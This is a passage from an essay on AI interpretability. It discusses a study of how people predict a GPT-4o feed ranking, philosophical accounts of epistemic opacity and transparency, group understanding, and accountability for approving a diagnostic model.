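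Part of the theory is true almost by definition, because a person who has found the right concept will predict correctly if the program applies it exactly as they would. The random swaps also limited accuracy regardless of understanding, because nobody could have predicted them. The more interesting result is that people rarely discovered concepts that were unfamiliar in this setting or had several unrelated parts.

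The boundary between the two groups of rankings is less clear than it looks from the averages. Popowski and colleagues decided for themselves which criteria each ranking met. In an earlier version of the study, one ranking ordered posts by likes divided by views, and people predicted it better than they should have been able to under the theory. Many had used other cues that happened to give the same answers, and people did worse in a follow-up study where the researchers chose posts for which those cues gave different answers. The researchers left this ranking out of the final study, partly because they weren't sure whether a combination of two features counts as compact.

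Such coincidences also affected the final study, where ranking each pair of posts by likes gave the same answer as ranking them by replies, retweets or views. One participant, whose ranking used a ratio of likes, retweets and views, put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time. Of all participants, 8% scored at least 80% while describing a rule that matched the real one weakly or not at all. Baer and colleagues had found the same gap between predicting and explaining with their wavy curves. A person with the wrong rule may do well for months and then fail when the posts change.

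### Failures that a concept doesn't predict

Each question paired a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth. Someone who can tell a hateful post from a polite one may not be able to predict how a program will rank two mildly rude ones. The study also used only political posts and no personalised rankings, so people might find real platforms' feeds harder to predict.

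Rare failures are a more serious problem. If a program misapplies a concept in one of every 1,000 comparisons, a person who answers 30 questions has only a 3% chance of seeing a failure. Someone who relies on the concept will also predict those failures wrongly, since they are the cases where the program departs from it. Lipton mentions image classifiers that mislabeled pictures after changes too small for people to notice. A person who has correctly predicted "cat" for a thousand photos of cats will also predict "cat" for an altered photo that the classifier mislabels.

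Popowski and colleagues accept that people often need to understand a program's internals to predict its errors. How much this matters depends on the user. Someone browsing for entertainment may only need to know that a feed favours popular posts and ranks inappropriate ones lower, but a user who writes about past self-harm to find others in recovery may need to know exactly what the program treats as inappropriate.

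In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt distinguishes a model's *functionality*, its internal calculations, from its *behaviour*, its outputs. Under one definition he mentions, a model is interpretable if a well-informed person can consistently predict its outputs. A ranking by writing quality partly meets this definition. But Mittelstadt describes holistic understanding as requiring one person to follow the steps that lead to every possible outcome, and nobody in the study came close to doing that with GPT-4o.

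### Computations that nobody can survey

Philosophers of science have faced a similar problem with computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, the steps that matter for justifying the result). The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A page of arithmetic is opaque to someone who hasn't read it, but not essentially opaque, because they could check it. Humphreys argues that the computations in most simulations are too fast and complicated for people to repeat or understand in practice, even in groups.

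Humphreys holds that what people can know depends on what they can do in practice, so he rejects the reply that they could, in principle, work out any simulation by hand. A more promising reply is that not every step is relevant. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may count a step as part of a proof's justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. Someone could similarly argue that single multiplications in a neural network don't matter if tests show that the network works, but this argument depends on whether the tests cover enough cases. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, responds to Humphreys by arguing that opacity comes in degrees, which allows for cases where people understand only some of the relevant steps.

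Even a complete record of a computation might not provide understanding. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of tape, but nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature in it. These concepts describe the water at a higher level than individual molecules. Similarly, "writing quality" describes a pattern in GPT-4o's ratings that a person would be very unlikely to find by reading its calculations. A person can have a useful concept for the results of a computation without following the computation, and vice versa.

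### Knowing the algorithm, the code or the run

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, argues that size, rather than speed, makes a computation opaque. A person can examine the code and logs after a fast run, but reading every step of a very large computation may take longer than a lifetime, and someone who managed it might still not see how the steps work together. Creel also criticises simulatability, Lipton's requirement that a person can step through the calculations behind a prediction. A person might be able to follow one path through a huge program only because it leads straight to an error message, and would learn almost nothing about the rest of the program.

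Creel instead distinguishes three kinds of knowledge:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the general procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Climate modellers often add local fixes that work but have no theoretical basis, and these can make it unclear which algorithm the finished model follows.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm, including how its parts interact.
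- *Run transparency* is knowledge of one particular run, with its hardware and data. When balloons carry telescopes high into the atmosphere, cosmic rays can corrupt the stored measurements, and nobody could discover this from the algorithm or the code.

A person can have any of these without the others. Someone who knows the weights of a small neural network can trace every unit's response to a picture and still not know what general rule the network has learned. In another case, Google researchers generated images to show which features a network used to recognize dumbbells. The images included arms, which suggested that the training photos had mostly shown people holding the dumbbells. Creel counts this as run transparency because it revealed a problem in the data, but the images didn't show which neurons to change.

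Creel concludes that people should look for the kind of transparency their purpose requires, even when full transparency is unattainable. The participants who worked out that their feed favoured well-written posts fell short of functional transparency, because they knew GPT-4o's task but not the procedure it used to judge quality.

### People are not transparent either

Lipton remarked that humans meet none of his three standards of transparency. Nobody can grasp a colleague's whole brain at once, explain each of its parts or prove that the colleague's training will succeed. People explain their decisions afterwards, but these explanations probably don't describe how their brains made those decisions. Yet we rely on doctors and judges, so it may seem unfair to demand more transparency from a model.

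The comparison shows that we can reasonably rely on a decision-maker without following its internal processes. But we also share most of our concepts with other people and know a good deal about the mistakes they make. Lipton's discussion of trust suggests that we can expect to lose nothing by giving a model control if it makes mistakes only where people make them too. If it fails on cases that people get right, such as the altered photos, human supervision may still be worthwhile. A good record on ordinary inputs is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a person, unless we also have reason to think that the model fails in familiar ways.

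### When a group understands

In large software projects and long proofs, each person may know only one part. Humphreys distinguishes this from the opacity of simulations, because people who divide up the work can together cover every step. That does not settle whether the group understands the whole.

According to *Group Understanding*, to understand that, why or how something is the case, one must represent the fact and the reasons for it, get them right, and grasp how they are connected. The simplest view of group understanding, that a group understands something when most of its members do, is hard to defend when members understand it for different reasons. Suppose one historian correctly attributes the fall of Rome to invasions and another correctly attributes it to corruption, and each rejects the other's explanation. Both understand something, but together they can't give a consistent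 account. Taking a majority vote on each reason separately doesn't solve the problem. If one of three analysts blames a pricing error on bad data, another blames faulty code and the third blames both, a majority accepts each cause but only one accepts the full explanation.

The paper therefore defends a second view, in which a group can understand something that no member understands. The reasons must be represented somewhere in the group, and the members must rely on one another, knowing that they share a goal they couldn't reach alone. For example, two car repair shops employ equally skilled specialists, but only those in the first trust one another and share what they find. If the brakes and the wheel alignment together cause a strange noise, both shops may get rid of it, but only the first can explain it. In a large laboratory, teams can rely on one another in the same way, so not every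 member has to rely directly on every other.

Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, reaches a similar view by treating understanding as a wide range of abilities. Someone who has memorised the answer to one question doesn't understand the subject, because they can't explain it in other words or say what would happen if things were different. A group itself counts as understanding if it has these abilities, if people can explain its behaviour by treating it as a single agent with beliefs and aims, and if this pattern of behaviour doesn't map simply onto its members. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, disagrees that group problem solving requires such an agent, arguing that "the group solved the problem" need only mean that several people brought about the result. Both sides can agree to test whether the people involved can together answer new questions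 about the system.

Software is relatively easy to divide because programmers write it in parts with known purposes. As Creel explains, a function that multiplies matrices guarantees a certain type of output for correct inputs, so other programmers can use it without reading its code. But errors can go unnoticed where one person's part connects to another's. Creel describes two widely used cosmology programs whose coding errors scientists discovered only when they compared the programs' results.

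Training a neural network doesn't produce parts with such guarantees. A thousand people could divide a language model's parameters among themselves, but they could tell one another little about any single parameter. Circuits are more promising parts, but a specialist in the quotation-mark circuit couldn't yet tell the other specialists everything they would need to know about it, because the explanation leaves out most of the circuit's connections to the rest of the network.

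### What one responsible person still lacks

Suppose a hospital director has to approve a diagnostic model. One team knows the training data, another the code and a third the test results, and together they can explain why the model is suitable for certain patients. The director can repeat what each team said, but may be unable to explain how the findings fit together, notice that two teams have made conflicting assumptions, or answer a new question without going back to the teams. The group may understand the model, but holistic understanding in Mittelstadt's sense has to belong to one person.

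This matters for accountability. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine argues that we can hold a group fully responsible only if it knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. If the same applies to individuals, we can fairly hold the director responsible for knowing who checked each part, which patients the tests left out and whether the teams compared their assumptions. It is harder to hold the director fully responsible for a failure caused by two parts interacting in a way none of the specialists could have foreseen.

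The director can also learn to predict the model's diagnoses by trying it on familiar cases, without relying on the teams' explanations. This may help the director notice when an ordinary case gets a strange result. But if the model makes a rare mistake on an unusual patient, the director may not know the right diagnosis either, and would again need a specialist to recognise the error.
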